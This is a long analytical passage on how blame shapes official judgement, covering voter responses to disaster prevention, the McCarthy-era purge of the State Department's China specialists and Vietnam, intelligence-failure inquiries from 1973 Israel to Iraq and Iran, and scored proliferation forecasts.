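Natural disasters allow a more direct test of how voters treat neglect. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes in nearly every American county from 1988 to 2004, looking at changes within each county and allowing for the national swing in each election. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Spending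 on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency training, won no votes that they could detect.

Preparedness did seem to work, though. Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on it prevented $7.37 of damage in a four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total after counting later years and allowing for interest and wear. The four-year figure is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of about $1.60 to $13. The average return on past projects also probably overstates the return on the next one, because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. But even the low end of the range would repay the money. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

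Two of their tests bear on the threshold model. If voters ignored preparedness because a later president would collect the credit, then projects begun and finished within one term should have won votes. They didn't, which counts against short tenure as the main explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a levee finished in one term may not face a flood for thirty years. The other test found that voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not relief spent on collective needs such as clearing debris, so they seem to respond to help they can see arriving.

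Voters may also reward prevention when they can see it. In the late 1990s the federal emergency agency, FEMA, gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. The programme, Project Impact, involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democratic vote rose 1.9 points more in the counties with grants than elsewhere. However, FEMA chose the communities, so they may have differed in other ways.

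Healy and Malhotra's data also show that the government paid for prevention when there was an enemy. Preparedness spending other than firefighting grants fell from $1.59 a person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, a fall they attribute to a shift of priorities towards terrorism. With the firefighting grants included, most of which were related to terrorism, the 2004 figure was $3.55. But terrorism in those years had also caused recent deaths and received constant press coverage, and the spending figures can't separate the effect of the enemy from the effect of the attention.

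Later work disputes the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, and 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20 percent wanted the reverse. They also described hypothetical governors running for re-election. Raising taxes and cutting other programmes to pay for prevention increased the share who would definitely vote for a governor by 9.9 points, while doing so to pay for relief increased it by only 1.5 points. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of the eleven disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures put on the ballot (82 percent), compared with about 75 percent of all measures that legislatures put there.

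Both sets of results can be right. Survey respondents were told exactly what the governor had done, while voters in the counties Healy and Malhotra studied may never have heard of the levee. Respondents could also approve of a hypothetical tax without paying it, although the referendum results suggest that this doesn't fully explain the difference.

Politicians may have misread the public as well. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short cite a 2022 study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short advises officials that a prevention project is unlikely to cause a backlash if it is bipartisan and not wasteful and they explain why it is needed. If he's right, some officials neglect prevention because they fear a backlash that is unlikely.

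### Why sensible voters might punish prevention

In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters can't see politicians' motives, so they have to consider what kind of person would spend heavily on prevention, as well as whether the spending is worthwhile. This explanation doesn't assume that voters are ignorant or short-sighted.

In an invented example of how this can go wrong, a hundred towns each need a levee. Eighty have honest mayors and twenty have mayors who take kickbacks from builders. All twenty corrupt mayors build. Forty of the honest mayors also build, and the other forty decide that repairing the school roof is more urgent. A third of the mayors who built are therefore corrupt, compared with a fifth of the possible challengers, so voters who want an honest mayor should replace the ones who built.

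Honest mayors who want to keep their jobs expect this and stop building levees. Only corrupt mayors then build them, so the voters' suspicion is fully justified. Voters know their town lacks a levee it needs, but they re-elect a mayor who didn't build one because he is more likely to be honest than his challenger.

An experimental game supports part of this reasoning. In *Who Do You Trust*, players acting as citizens could contribute money to prevent a disaster, and a leader who knew the true cost could exaggerate it. When the rules let the leader profit from excess contributions, citizens trusted the leader less and contributed less. But Gilens, Mendelberg and Short found that most of their respondents didn't think the risk of misspent funds was a compelling reason to prefer relief.

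The problem could easily arise inside a government. An agency that asks for money to prevent a slow hazard will usually run the resulting programme, so a budget office can't tell whether the agency is acting out of concern or ambition. But the same is true of an agency that asks for money to counter a rival. The model can explain why prevention is underfunded, but not why budget offices would be more suspicious of requests about diffuse hazards than of requests about rivals.

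### Harm by inaction

People usually judge someone less harshly for letting a harm happen than for causing it, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked participants about a tennis player who hopes his opponent will fall ill before a match, and who knows that the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. In one version, the player recommends the dressing. In another, the opponent orders it without his recommendation and the player says nothing. The player wants and gets the same result in both versions, but many participants thought recommending the dressing was worse than keeping quiet. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) replicated the finding.

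A related result is less secure. Ritov and Baron (1990) reported that many people would refuse a vaccine that might kill a child, even when the disease was more likely to do so. Connolly and Reb (2003) asked the questions differently and found little sign of this bias.

People also seem to know that inaction attracts less punishment. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) let players take money from someone else either by choosing to take it or by letting a timer run out. More of them let the timer run out when a third person could punish them.

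These findings seem to protect an official who keeps quiet, including about a rival, but less so when he has a duty to act. Haidt and Baron (1996) found that people drew less of a distinction between acts and omissions when a person's role made him responsible for the victim. The effect can also reverse after an earlier failure. Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002) described to participants two football coaches whose teams had just lost. One changed the line-up, the other didn't, and both lost again. Most participants expected the coach who had changed nothing to feel more regret, but when there was no earlier defeat, they expected more regret from the coach who had made changes.

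An analyst who covers a rival state resembles the coach who has already lost. The analyst's job is to watch the rival, and there is normally some earlier hostile act on record, so silence looks like a choice and can be called appeasement. With a diffuse hazard, there is often nobody assigned to watch it and no previous disaster to point to, so an official who says nothing about it seems to be doing the job as usual. If this is right, neglecting a hazard should start to draw blame as soon as an agency puts someone in charge of it, or after the first serious accident.

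The public doesn't condemn every failure to confront an aggressor. Tomz (2007) asked Americans to judge a president's response to one country invading another. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president threatened to intervene and then backed down than when he stayed out from the start. Much of the penalty for softness may therefore come from breaking earlier promises to be tough.

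Omission bias also gives an official a reason to fear starting a war, because he would have caused the harm himself. His safest course may be to warn loudly about the rival and leave the decision to somebody else. This is an inference from experiments about salad dressing and football. A proper test would describe the same harm to participants and vary only whether an enemy caused it.

### From councils to secret agencies

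Unlike the English councils, secret agencies receive no published grades from outside inspectors and face no elections. The public never hears of most of their failures, and learns of the rest mainly through attacks, leaks or inquiries. Punishment from outside is therefore likely to be rare but severe, and to fall mostly on missed threats that an enemy's actions have made obvious. A false alarm that leads to no action can stay secret. Secrecy probably makes the penalties for misjudging a rival more lopsided than anything in the council data, except when a false alarm leads to something as public as the invasion of Iraq.

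Of the studies above, the Danish experiment seems to apply best to security agencies. Ministers and congressional committees judge agency heads much as the councillors in that experiment judged school heads, from reports about work they did not see. The experiment is a weaker guide to how a supervisor treats an analyst, because the supervisor knows how hard the judgement was. He may also have signed off on it, which gives him a reason to defend the analyst or to find a scapegoat.

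Negativity bias alone does not make anyone hawkish either. A council could get the same bad grade for timidity as for recklessness, and voters would punish it either way. Fear of blame pushes officials towards confrontation only if they expect the lopsided penalties of the threshold model, and they probably learn to expect those penalties from what has happened to colleagues in their own agencies.

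## The "Who lost China" purge and its effect on later officials

In 1949 Mao Zedong's Communists won China's civil war, and the US-backed Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, retreated to Taiwan. Republicans demanded to know who had lost China. In February 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy accused the State Department of harbouring communist agents and sympathisers. Over the next five years the department got rid of several of its leading China specialists, the so-called China hands, which set a frightening example for other American diplomats.

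Many writers think that later officials learned from this purge never to look soft on communism in Asia, and that this lesson helped lead the United States into the Vietnam War.

### What the China hands had reported

John S. Service, a political officer in wartime China, described Chiang's government as harsh and as weak both economically and militarily, according to ADST's *The State Department Under the Red Scare* (2020), which draws on an archive of diplomats' recollections. He thought Washington should not underestimate Mao's forces and would have to deal with them.

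John Paton Davies, a boyhood friend of Service's, advised the American general in China. After visiting Mao's headquarters in 1944, he wrote that "China's destiny is not Chiang's but theirs", according to a New York Review of Books essay on his memoirs. He also advised against abandoning Chiang, and later admitted underestimating how seriously the Communists took their ideology. John Carter Vincent, who became head of the department's Far Eastern office in 1945, thought the Nationalists hopelessly corrupt. O. Edmund Clubb had reported since the early 1930s that the Communists were gaining popular support.

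All four men had judged the two sides' prospects correctly, so they had committed neither a miss nor a false alarm. They were punished anyway, because they seemed to sympathise with the enemy. As Davies put it, their accusers assumed that the diplomats had "willed and plotted to bring about" what they had predicted.

No good evidence has emerged that the men were traitors. According to a letter in The Foreign Service Journal (2008), the names of Davies, Vincent and Service do not appear in the Venona files, decoded messages between Soviet intelligence officers that the government released in the 1990s. Even a writer who blames the diplomats' reports for Chiang's defeat does not call the men Soviet agents, according to the same letter.

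In 1945 the FBI arrested Service on suspicion of passing classified documents to *Amerasia*, a journal on Far Eastern affairs. The case against him collapsed, and showing papers to trusted reporters was an accepted practice (a consul general had told Davies in the 1930s that it was permissible). But the episode gave later investigators something to hold against him besides his opinions.

### The loyalty hearings

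President Truman had set up a loyalty programme in 1947. Each department had its own board to examine employees, and a Loyalty Review Board checked the departmental boards' decisions. AFSA, the American diplomats' professional association, has published Service's account of his own case. At first a board needed a reasonable basis for thinking an official disloyal. The government then changed the test to reasonable doubt about his loyalty, and the boards had to reconsider every case. An official who would have passed the old test because there was no evidence against him could now fail because of an accusation he could not disprove. Each new accusation also reopened the case, so no clearance was final.

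The State Department defended Service at first. A Senate committee under Millard Tydings reported in his favour, but Tydings lost his seat in November 1950, and the department became more cautious. Its own board cleared Service again in July 1951. The Loyalty Review Board then held a hearing, at which a staff member asked whether the "C-C Clique" in his reports meant the Chinese Communists. The clique was a right-wing faction of Chiang's party, named after two brothers called Chen. When Service read the transcript, he realised that the board was now considering whether he had wilfully disclosed confidential information, rather than whether he had communist associations. It ruled against him, and the department dismissed him in December 1951. He believed that the White House had made the decision. Six years later the Supreme Court ordered his reinstatement.

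Davies went through nine examinations between 1949 and 1954. The first eight found no evidence of disloyalty. The ninth considered his "judgment, discretion and reliability" and found against him. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, dismissed him in November 1954. Davies set up a furniture factory in Peru. The government restored his security clearance only in 1969, when he was 60, and he received a minimal pension. George Kennan, his former chief, wrote in the *New York Times* that the country had lost a decade and a half of a talented officer's services. He hoped the memory would inspire the department to show more loyalty to its staff.

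Vincent's punishment began with his postings. Loftus, in *The Exile of a China Hand*, describes how the department gave up on making him ambassador to Costa Rica because the nomination looked certain to fail, and sent him instead to Tangier, a post that needed no Senate approval. He had to return to Washington at least three times to testify. In December 1952 the Loyalty Review Board recommended his dismissal, and the department suspended him, so he could no longer read even his own telegrams. Dulles lifted the suspension but forced him to retire in March 1953.

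Clubb, the last American official to leave China, was running the department's China desk when it suspended him as a possible security risk. It eventually cleared him of every allegation but gave him what *A Loyal China Hand*, a Los Angeles Times editorial on his death, calls "a meaningless job". He resigned, so a count of dismissals would leave him out, as it would Vincent.

Published counts of the officers affected are rough. E. J. Kahn's book *The China Hands* lists thirteen Foreign Service officers, but their careers suffered to very different degrees. The *Foreign Service Journal* (2010) calls Service the first China specialist, and one of the first of "dozens" of officers, to be fired as a result of McCarthyism, but those dozens aren't limited to China specialists. Neither figure shows how many China specialists lost their jobs.

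Other officers could learn from these cases that a supportive department might not protect them for long, and that a signed report might be used against them years later. Service was dismissed in 1951 partly because of work he had done by 1945. Clear records of who gave what advice can make officials accountable for neglecting a hazard, but here such records helped politicians punish men for correct advice.

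Whether a specialist was accused also depended on what had happened in the country he studied. John King Fairbank, a historian of China at Harvard, had to testify before a Senate subcommittee and a Pentagon loyalty board, although he kept his tenured post. Nobody questioned the loyalty of Edwin Reischauer, who taught with him but specialised in Japan, which the United States had not "lost".

### How the fear could have spread

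Service later described a department paralysed by fear of another political catastrophe like the loss of China. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, he said the department could do nothing in the Far East that its harshest Republican critic might call favourable to the Communists. Nominees for posts had to promise publicly to do nothing to bring about recognition of Communist China. Years later, when two officers wrote a paper suggesting that Washington might deal with two Chinas, people thought it very bold.

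Service was a victim of the purge and was outside the department for much of this period. Joseph Jova, who was political officer in Tangier under Vincent and later ambassador to Mexico, gave more direct evidence of self-censorship. He recalled that "one would have been foolish not to watch what one was reporting", and that he added caveats to make sure his reports had an all-American point of view. He was writing about Morocco, so the fear had spread well beyond China.

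The fear may have lasted longer in some places than in others. *McCarthyism and Eisenhower's State Department, 1953-1961*, a dissertation that looks closely at the department's Latin American branch, finds that trained diplomats with more nuanced views had lost influence by 1954. They recovered some of it in Eisenhower's second term, but still faced opposition from hard-liners who had survived the McCarthy years.

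A purge can also make an agency more hawkish without frightening anybody, by changing who works there. If the department removes officers who doubt Chiang and promotes those who admire him, its reports will become friendlier to Chiang even if every author is sincere. New appointments could correct that fairly quickly, but fear could persist because the new officers would also have heard about the purge.

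The best-known account of the purge's effects is an essay by James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson 1968) described the Far Eastern bureau that President Kennedy inherited as the most rigid of the government's regional divisions. The bureau had lost its best China experts, and those who remained generally believed in isolating China. Averell Harriman took over the bureau in December 1961 and changed its staff, but there was almost no effort to bring back the exiled experts.

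Thomson also wrote that fear discouraged officers in the field from reporting the strengths of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, or the weaknesses of President Ngo Dinh Diem's government. They remembered what had happened to colleagues who wrote frankly from China. Some superiors also discouraged such reports. Frederick Nolting, the ambassador in Saigon, refused to sign off on them.

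Nolting's refusals are weak evidence of the purge's effect, because an ambassador had done much the same before it. In *Oral History Interview with John S. Service* (1981), Service recalls that Patrick Hurley, the ambassador to China in 1945, threatened to break him if he interfered and kept the embassy staff from reporting anything unfavourable. When Hurley went to Washington, the political officers sent a frank joint telegram without his knowledge, which enraged him. An ambassador who has staked his reputation on a foreign leader has his own reasons to suppress bad news about that leader.

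### Thomson's other causes

Thomson called the legacy of the 1950s "a first and central ingredient" in the Vietnam decisions, but he gave about a dozen others. Even without McCarthy, the government would have had few real experts on Vietnam. The State Department had long treated Saigon as an offshoot of the Paris embassy and staffed it with French speakers who knew mainly Europe and talked mostly to the French-speaking urban elite. As Vietnam became more important, overworked senior officials also took the decisions away from the specialists. Thomson thought the senior officials' exhaustion was the most underrated cause.

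He did find a career incentive unrelated to looking soft. A typical desk officer inherited a policy towards a country, kept it intact for two to four years and passed it to a successor. The department generally promoted people for doing this, which favoured existing policy. In Vietnam that policy was a growing military commitment, so the caution that might have prevented a rash new venture helped to sustain this one.

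Fear of dismissal explains little of what Thomson saw in the White House. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued against escalation for years. His colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate, heard him out and carried on as before. President Johnson used to greet another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson thought most doubters kept quiet to preserve their "effectiveness", the standing with superiors that might let them win a later argument. But Ball and Moyers were political appointees, and a career officer who expected to spend another twenty years in the department may well have felt less free to speak.

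Johnson treated Vice President Hubert Humphrey less gently. In February 1965 Humphrey sent him a memorandum warning that a larger war would do the Democrats more political harm than getting out. The history website Not Even Past notes that there is no definitive evidence that Johnson read it, although Moyers said he had passed it on. According to *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* (Logevall, 2004), Johnson was annoyed by the advice and kept Humphrey out of Vietnam meetings for most of a year. So even officials who didn't remember the 1950s could see in 1965 that dovish advice could hurt their standing.

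### Did the purge help to cause the escalation of 1965?

Johnson began sustained bombing of North Vietnam in February 1965 and sent the first combat battalions to the South in March. In late July he approved sending another 50,000 troops immediately and privately agreed to send 50,000 more by the end of the year.

David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) is the most famous attempt to explain how this happened. *The architects of the Vietnam War knew it was doomed* (2026) sums up his answer as hubris and ignorance. If ignorance was the problem, the purge is an obvious possible cause. The *Los Angeles Times* editorial suggests that the exiled experts could have reminded policymakers that China and Vietnam were old enemies, which might have weakened the case for fighting in Vietnam to contain China.

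Logevall's archival research makes it hard to accept that timid reporting kept bad news from senior officials in 1965. They already knew about the friction between China and Vietnam, the split between China and the Soviet Union, and the weakness of the government in Saigon. In June 1965 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told a British politician that nobody at the centre of policymaking talked about winning. A State Department intelligence report in July said that North Vietnam had "repeatedly" shown interest in negotiations.

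The loss of expertise and the cautious cables may have mattered more in the winter of 1961–62, when Kennedy expanded military aid to South Vietnam. Thomson says policymakers only began to accept that China and the Soviet Union had split in the first weeks of 1962. Even then the effect may have been modest, because Service thought the Pentagon and the CIA had become the main influences on Far East policy and the State Department no longer had much influence.

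There is better evidence that politicians drew a lesson from China. In January 1964 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told Johnson in a memorandum that Truman had suffered politically because most Americans came to believe he could have done more to save China. Bundy expected the same to happen to Johnson if the United States seemed to be the first to quit in Saigon. Johnson told his ambassador there that he would not be the president who let Southeast Asia go the way of China.

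But the same history could support the opposite advice. Bundy was replying to Senator Mike Mansfield, who had reminded Johnson that the public had asked "Who got us into this mess?" as well as "Who lost China?" Mansfield's memorandum to Johnson proposed a peaceful settlement to avoid another Korea and perhaps another China. In his reply to Mansfield, in the same set of papers, McNamara argued mainly from strategy, predicting that Laos would come under North Vietnamese domination, that Thailand would become very shaky, and that threatened countries elsewhere would doubt American promises.

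Johnson later claimed that the Democrats lost the 1952 election because of the fall of China. Logevall thinks this was a poor reading of history, and that the long, inconclusive war in Korea probably did them more harm. He also doubts that withdrawal in 1965 would have hurt Johnson very much politically, despite Johnson's fear of looking soft. Johnson had just beaten Barry Goldwater, a hawk, by a landslide, the most respected Democrats in the Senate opposed a larger war, and large majorities of the public supported negotiations.

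*The War Bells Have Rung*, from the University of Virginia Press, observes that historians who say Johnson had little choice often include this fear among the pressures on him. Logevall argues that Johnson did have a choice. In his account, escalation was the easiest course in the short term for a president whose predecessors had all increased the commitment. Johnson also worried about the credibility of his country, his party and above all himself, and feared that a defeat would humiliate him personally. On this view, the memory of China may have been one of his reasons for escalating, but it did not compel him to do so.

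Francis Bator, Johnson's deputy national security adviser, admits he was fond of him. Bator (2007), in *No Good Choices*, argues that Johnson escalated mainly because he believed Congress would kill the Great Society, his programme of social legislation, if he backed away from Vietnam. In late July 1965 the bills on voting rights and Medicare were close to their final negotiations in Congress. Johnson gave his commander nearly all the troops he wanted, but refused to call up the reserves, raise taxes or ask Congress for a new resolution, and he understated the troop numbers in public. If Johnson had only wanted to look tough, he would have had little reason to hide how many troops he was sending. The secrecy makes more sense if he also feared that an open debate about the war would endanger his bills.

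The Foreign Service Journal (2021) quotes a remark by Lyndon Johnson from Stanley Karnow's history of the Vietnam War. Johnson called losing the Great Society "a terrible thought", but said that being responsible for losing a war to the Communists was worse.

Other historians think Johnson and his advisers meant what they said about communism. In a recorded call, Johnson told Bundy that the communists "may just chase you right into your own kitchen", which *Not Even Past* treats as evidence that he really feared a communist victory would lead to trouble elsewhere. Bator warns against taking such talk literally, since Johnson often exaggerated to persuade people or let off steam. The same warning applies to his remarks about China. David Kaiser, whose book is the subject of *A Confirmed Cold Warrior?*, traces the war largely to policies that the State and Defense Departments adopted in the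 mid-1950s, which called for a military response to communist aggression almost anywhere. Those policies aren't entirely separate from the purge, because the State Department was forcing out China specialists at about the time it adopted them.

Some of the officials who pressed hardest for action had no personal experience of the purge. In January 1965 Bundy and McNamara told Johnson that the existing policy was failing and urged him to change it. Bundy had spent most of the 1950s at Harvard and McNamara at Ford, so neither had watched State Department colleagues lose their careers. The loss of China could make them worry about the president's political future, but it gave them little reason to worry about their own careers.

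A historian could test whether the purge changed career officials' advice by comparing reports on Diem from officers who had served in China in the 1940s with reports from officers who had worked elsewhere or joined later. If fear influenced the reports, the China veterans should have criticized Diem less than colleagues who saw the same events. Most of the evidence that the purge influenced officials still comes from the recollections of its victims and of people who regretted the war.

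## How inquiries into intelligence failures change later judgements

The China hands lost their careers although they had judged the two sides' prospects correctly. Official inquiries should be fairer because they start from a real failure, such as a surprise attack or a war based on bad information. But the members of the panel that a government or parliament appoints already know what happened when they read the old reports. They may blame individuals or the way the agencies work. The agencies then adopt new rules, and analysts approach the next case determined not to repeat the last mistake.

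If missed threats draw more blame than false alarms, officials should lose their jobs more often after a missed threat than after a false alarm, and analysts should be more willing to warn about rivals after most inquiries.

### Israel after 1973

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence, under Eli Zeira, had still rated war unlikely the day before. Zeira's analysts believed that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. That spring the army had gone on a costly alert against Zeira's advice, and no attack had come, which strengthened his reputation. In early October a lieutenant in the south, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote that Egypt's military exercises might be cover for an attack. His superior, David Gedalia, did not pass the warning on.

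The Agranat Commission, led by the president of the Supreme Court, issued its first findings in April 1974. Its members recommended removing the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, along with Zeira, Zeira's deputy, the head of the Egyptian desk and Gedalia. They cleared the prime minister, Golda Meir, and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, of direct responsibility, but public anger forced Meir to resign within days. The commissioners also wanted the Foreign Ministry and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, to make their own assessments. The army set up a small unit to argue against the prevailing view.

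Elazar's successor, Mordechai Gur, made the opposite mistake. When President Anwar Sadat of Egypt offered to visit Jerusalem in November 1977, Gur warned in a newspaper interview that the offer might be a deception like the one before the 1973 war. Sadat came, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979. One general's interview is weak evidence about a whole army, but Gur had got his job because Elazar lost it over the failure to foresee the 1973 attack.

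### The 2001 attacks and Iraq's weapons

Nobody lost a job because of the American inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission wrote in July 2004 that it did not aim to assign individual blame. It found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and told the agencies to share what they knew. Congress then created the post of Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies. The CIA's inspector general later recommended that special boards review the conduct of several officials, including the former director, George Tenet, but Tenet's successor, Porter Goss, declined to convene them.

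Three panels investigated the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the main judgements in the official estimate of October 2002 were overstated or unsupported by the intelligence. The senators blamed groupthink and "layering", in which analysts build one assessment on another without carrying the doubts forward. George Tenet, the CIA director, had announced his resignation in June, citing his family, and in December President Bush gave him the Presidential Medal of Freedom. Tenet's successor, Porter Goss, removed the agency's head of analysis, Jami Miscik, that winter, but as part of a wider clear-out of senior staff.

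Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led a British review that reported the same month. He and his colleagues blamed no individual for the British assessments. They said they hoped that John Scarlett, who had chaired the committee that produced the assessments, would still become head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, and he did. But they recommended that future chairmen be very senior people who were beyond influence, and therefore probably in their last post. A chairman who expects no further promotion has less career incentive to please a minister.

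The third panel, led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, told President Bush in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It named organisations rather than individuals, and asked the new director to consider reorganising or closely supervising three of them. Two months later the *Washington Post* reported that two army analysts who had misjudged Iraq's aluminium tubes had received performance awards in each of the previous three years. By contrast, the CIA's centre for weapons analysis had forced out the critics of Curve Ball, an informant who fabricated his claims.

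A 2007 directive required analysts to describe the quality of their sources, state their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues were former intelligence officers who reviewed the Iraq estimates for the CIA's director. In *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (2005), they argued that only fundamental changes at the grass roots would improve the work.

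Of these five inquiries, only the Agranat Commission recommended removing named officials, and it was investigating a miss. The attacks of 2001 were also a miss, but nobody lost a post over them, so the kind of error can't be the whole explanation. It may matter more whether the failure can be traced to particular people. A handful of Israeli officers were responsible for the judgement that war was unlikely, while the clues to the 2001 attacks were scattered among several agencies. Five cases are too few to separate this from other differences between Israel and the United States.

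Some errors never lead to an inquiry. In *Why Bad Things Happen*, a CIA veteran who taught a course on intelligence failures observes that analysts' failures to foresee developments that favour the United States get little public attention. An analyst who overlooks a rival's willingness to compromise therefore has little reason to fear an inquiry.

### The missile estimates

Congress has also ordered an inquiry when nothing had gone visibly wrong. In 1995 the agencies estimated that, for the next 15 years, no country other than the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states. Republicans in Congress thought the estimate far too reassuring and set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary. In July 1998 its members concluded that North Korea or Iran could build such a missile within about five years of deciding to, and that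 the United States might have little or no warning. Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan.

The agencies' next major missile estimate, in 1999, used a different standard. It covered what each country *could* do as well as what it was likely to do, counted a missile as a threat from its first flight test rather than from its deployment, and included missiles that could reach only Alaska or Hawaii. Some analysts objected that focusing so much on what countries could do gave too much credence to implausible developments. The new standard made the threat look nearer even where the evidence about a country had not changed.

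The 1995 estimate was right on its own terms, since no new country had such a missile by 2010. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017. The commissioners could reply that they had described how little warning there would be and had not predicted a date.

Joseph Cirincione, a critic of missile defence, argued in the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failure* (2002) that such reports had diverted the government from countering terrorism. Missile defence received $8 billion a year, compared with $1.7 billion for programmes against terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. He was writing six months after the 2001 attacks, so he had the benefit of hindsight, as inquiries do. But his argument suggests that an agency anxious to satisfy its critics about one danger has less money and attention for others, which panels seldom consider.

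### Accountability ping-pong

Tetlock and Mellers call this pattern "accountability ping-pong". Critics attack an agency for a miss, so it lowers its threshold for warning. It then issues false alarms, other critics attack it for those, and it raises the threshold again. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) summarises the lesson analysts learn as "don't make the last mistake".

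Moving the threshold doesn't make an agency better at telling real dangers from imaginary ones. Suppose an agency considers 100 real dangers and 100 imaginary ones, and catches 69 of the real ones while raising 31 false alarms. If it lowers its threshold after an inquiry into a miss, it catches 84 real dangers but raises 50 false alarms. If it instead raises its threshold after an inquiry into a false alarm, it has only 16 false alarms but catches only 50 real dangers. (The figures assume that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve for each group, with the averages one standard deviation apart.) To catch 84 real dangers with only 16 false alarms, the agency would need better evidence or better analysis.

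Tetlock and Mellers think that alternating blame makes such improvement less likely, because agencies put their effort into defending old judgements and making new ones hard to check. They invent a forecast that North Korea will quite likely continue its present policy, although a new leadership raises the possibility of sharp shifts towards either confrontation or conciliation. The forecaster could claim to have been right whether North Korea attacked Seoul or opened its economy.

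New rules can have the same defect. After the 2001 attacks, reformers wanted agencies to share more information, and critics faulted the CIA for staying off SIPRNet, a shared network. In 2010 a soldier in Iraq copied thousands of confidential documents from that network for WikiLeaks, and the CIA's refusal then looked wise. The agencies also require trainees to learn structured techniques for avoiding bias, but in 2011 Tetlock and Mellers found no evidence that these techniques had the assumed benefits.

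Few politicians would admit to accepting any risk of missing a radiological attack on an American city. But eliminating that risk would require analysts to accept unlimited false alarms, so politicians find it easier to leave the acceptable level of risk vague and criticise the result.

### From Iraq to Syria and Iran

The agencies' judgements about Iraq fit this account fairly well. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's weapons programmes were much more advanced than intelligence agencies had believed. *Why Did ‘Intelligence’ Fail Britain and America in Iraq?*, published by E-International Relations, says that analysts then tended to overestimate Iraq. Butler's team also thought that over-reaction to earlier errors had influenced the British assessments. The agencies also failed to anticipate the attacks of 2001. A reading guide from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation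 describes one scholar's argument that such failures led many analysts to go straight to worst-case estimates.

American analysts became harder to convince after the intelligence failure over Iraq. *Article Review 119* (Bakich 2019) discusses Cullen Nutt's comparison of American and Israeli judgements of secret nuclear programmes in Libya and Syria. Israel had missed Libya's programme until Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give it up in December 2003. The CIA's most recent major error by then was the false alarm about Iraq.

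Israel and the United States had very similar intelligence on a mysterious building in eastern Syria. The Israelis urgently investigated whether it was a nuclear reactor, while the CIA continued to believe that Syria had no nuclear ambitions. In 2007 the Mossad gave the CIA photographs from inside the building that showed North Korean and Syrian scientists at a reactor. Even then, American officials said they had only "low confidence" that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme. Vice President Dick Cheney questioned the analysts repeatedly but could not change their minds. So fear of repeating a false alarm about a hostile state can outweigh pressure from a hawkish superior.

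Bakich accepts that neither the evidence nor the leaders' wishes explain the difference, but objects that past failure doesn't always have this effect. If it did, the attacks of 2001 would have made American analysts quick to see links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The agencies remained sceptical, while political and defence officials believed in the links. Within the agencies, terrorism analysts were more inclined than regional experts to see a connection, so the lesson people draw from a failure may depend on what they already believed.

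The November 2007 estimate on Iran is the hardest case to classify. In 2005 the agencies had said with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In the 2007 estimate they said, also with high confidence, that it had halted its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. The commentator Norman Podhoretz suspected that they were overcorrecting after being criticised over Iraq. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (2008) points out that the agencies had greatly changed their assessment of Iran's intentions but had barely changed their assessment of its capability.

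The estimate's findings don't look like an overcorrection. In 2015 international inspectors concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and only scattered activities afterwards. Analysts who only feared another false alarm would also have had little reason to claim high confidence. The presentation was more open to criticism. A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" excluded Iran's declared enrichment of uranium, which continued and was the slowest step towards a bomb, so the opening sentence was more reassuring than the estimate as a whole. Nutt thinks scepticism after Iraq helped the agencies to be accurate about Iran. Bakich replies that this makes the argument less clear, since thin evidence alone may have made analysts sceptical.

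### What scored forecasts show

Individual cases can't show whether analysts lean towards false alarms in general. For that, researchers need many forecasts with known outcomes.

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored nearly 200 American judgements from 1957 to 1966 about whether particular countries would seek nuclear weapons. Close to 80 percent were correct, but the early ones were poor. According to the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, in the estimates of 1957 and 1958, only 43 percent of the events that analysts treated as certain happened, compared with 94 percent in those of 1960 to 1966. Most of the early errors were false alarms, and analysts repeatedly misjudged Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan and West Germany, among others. Those five were friendly states, so a wish to look tough on rivals can't explain the errors.

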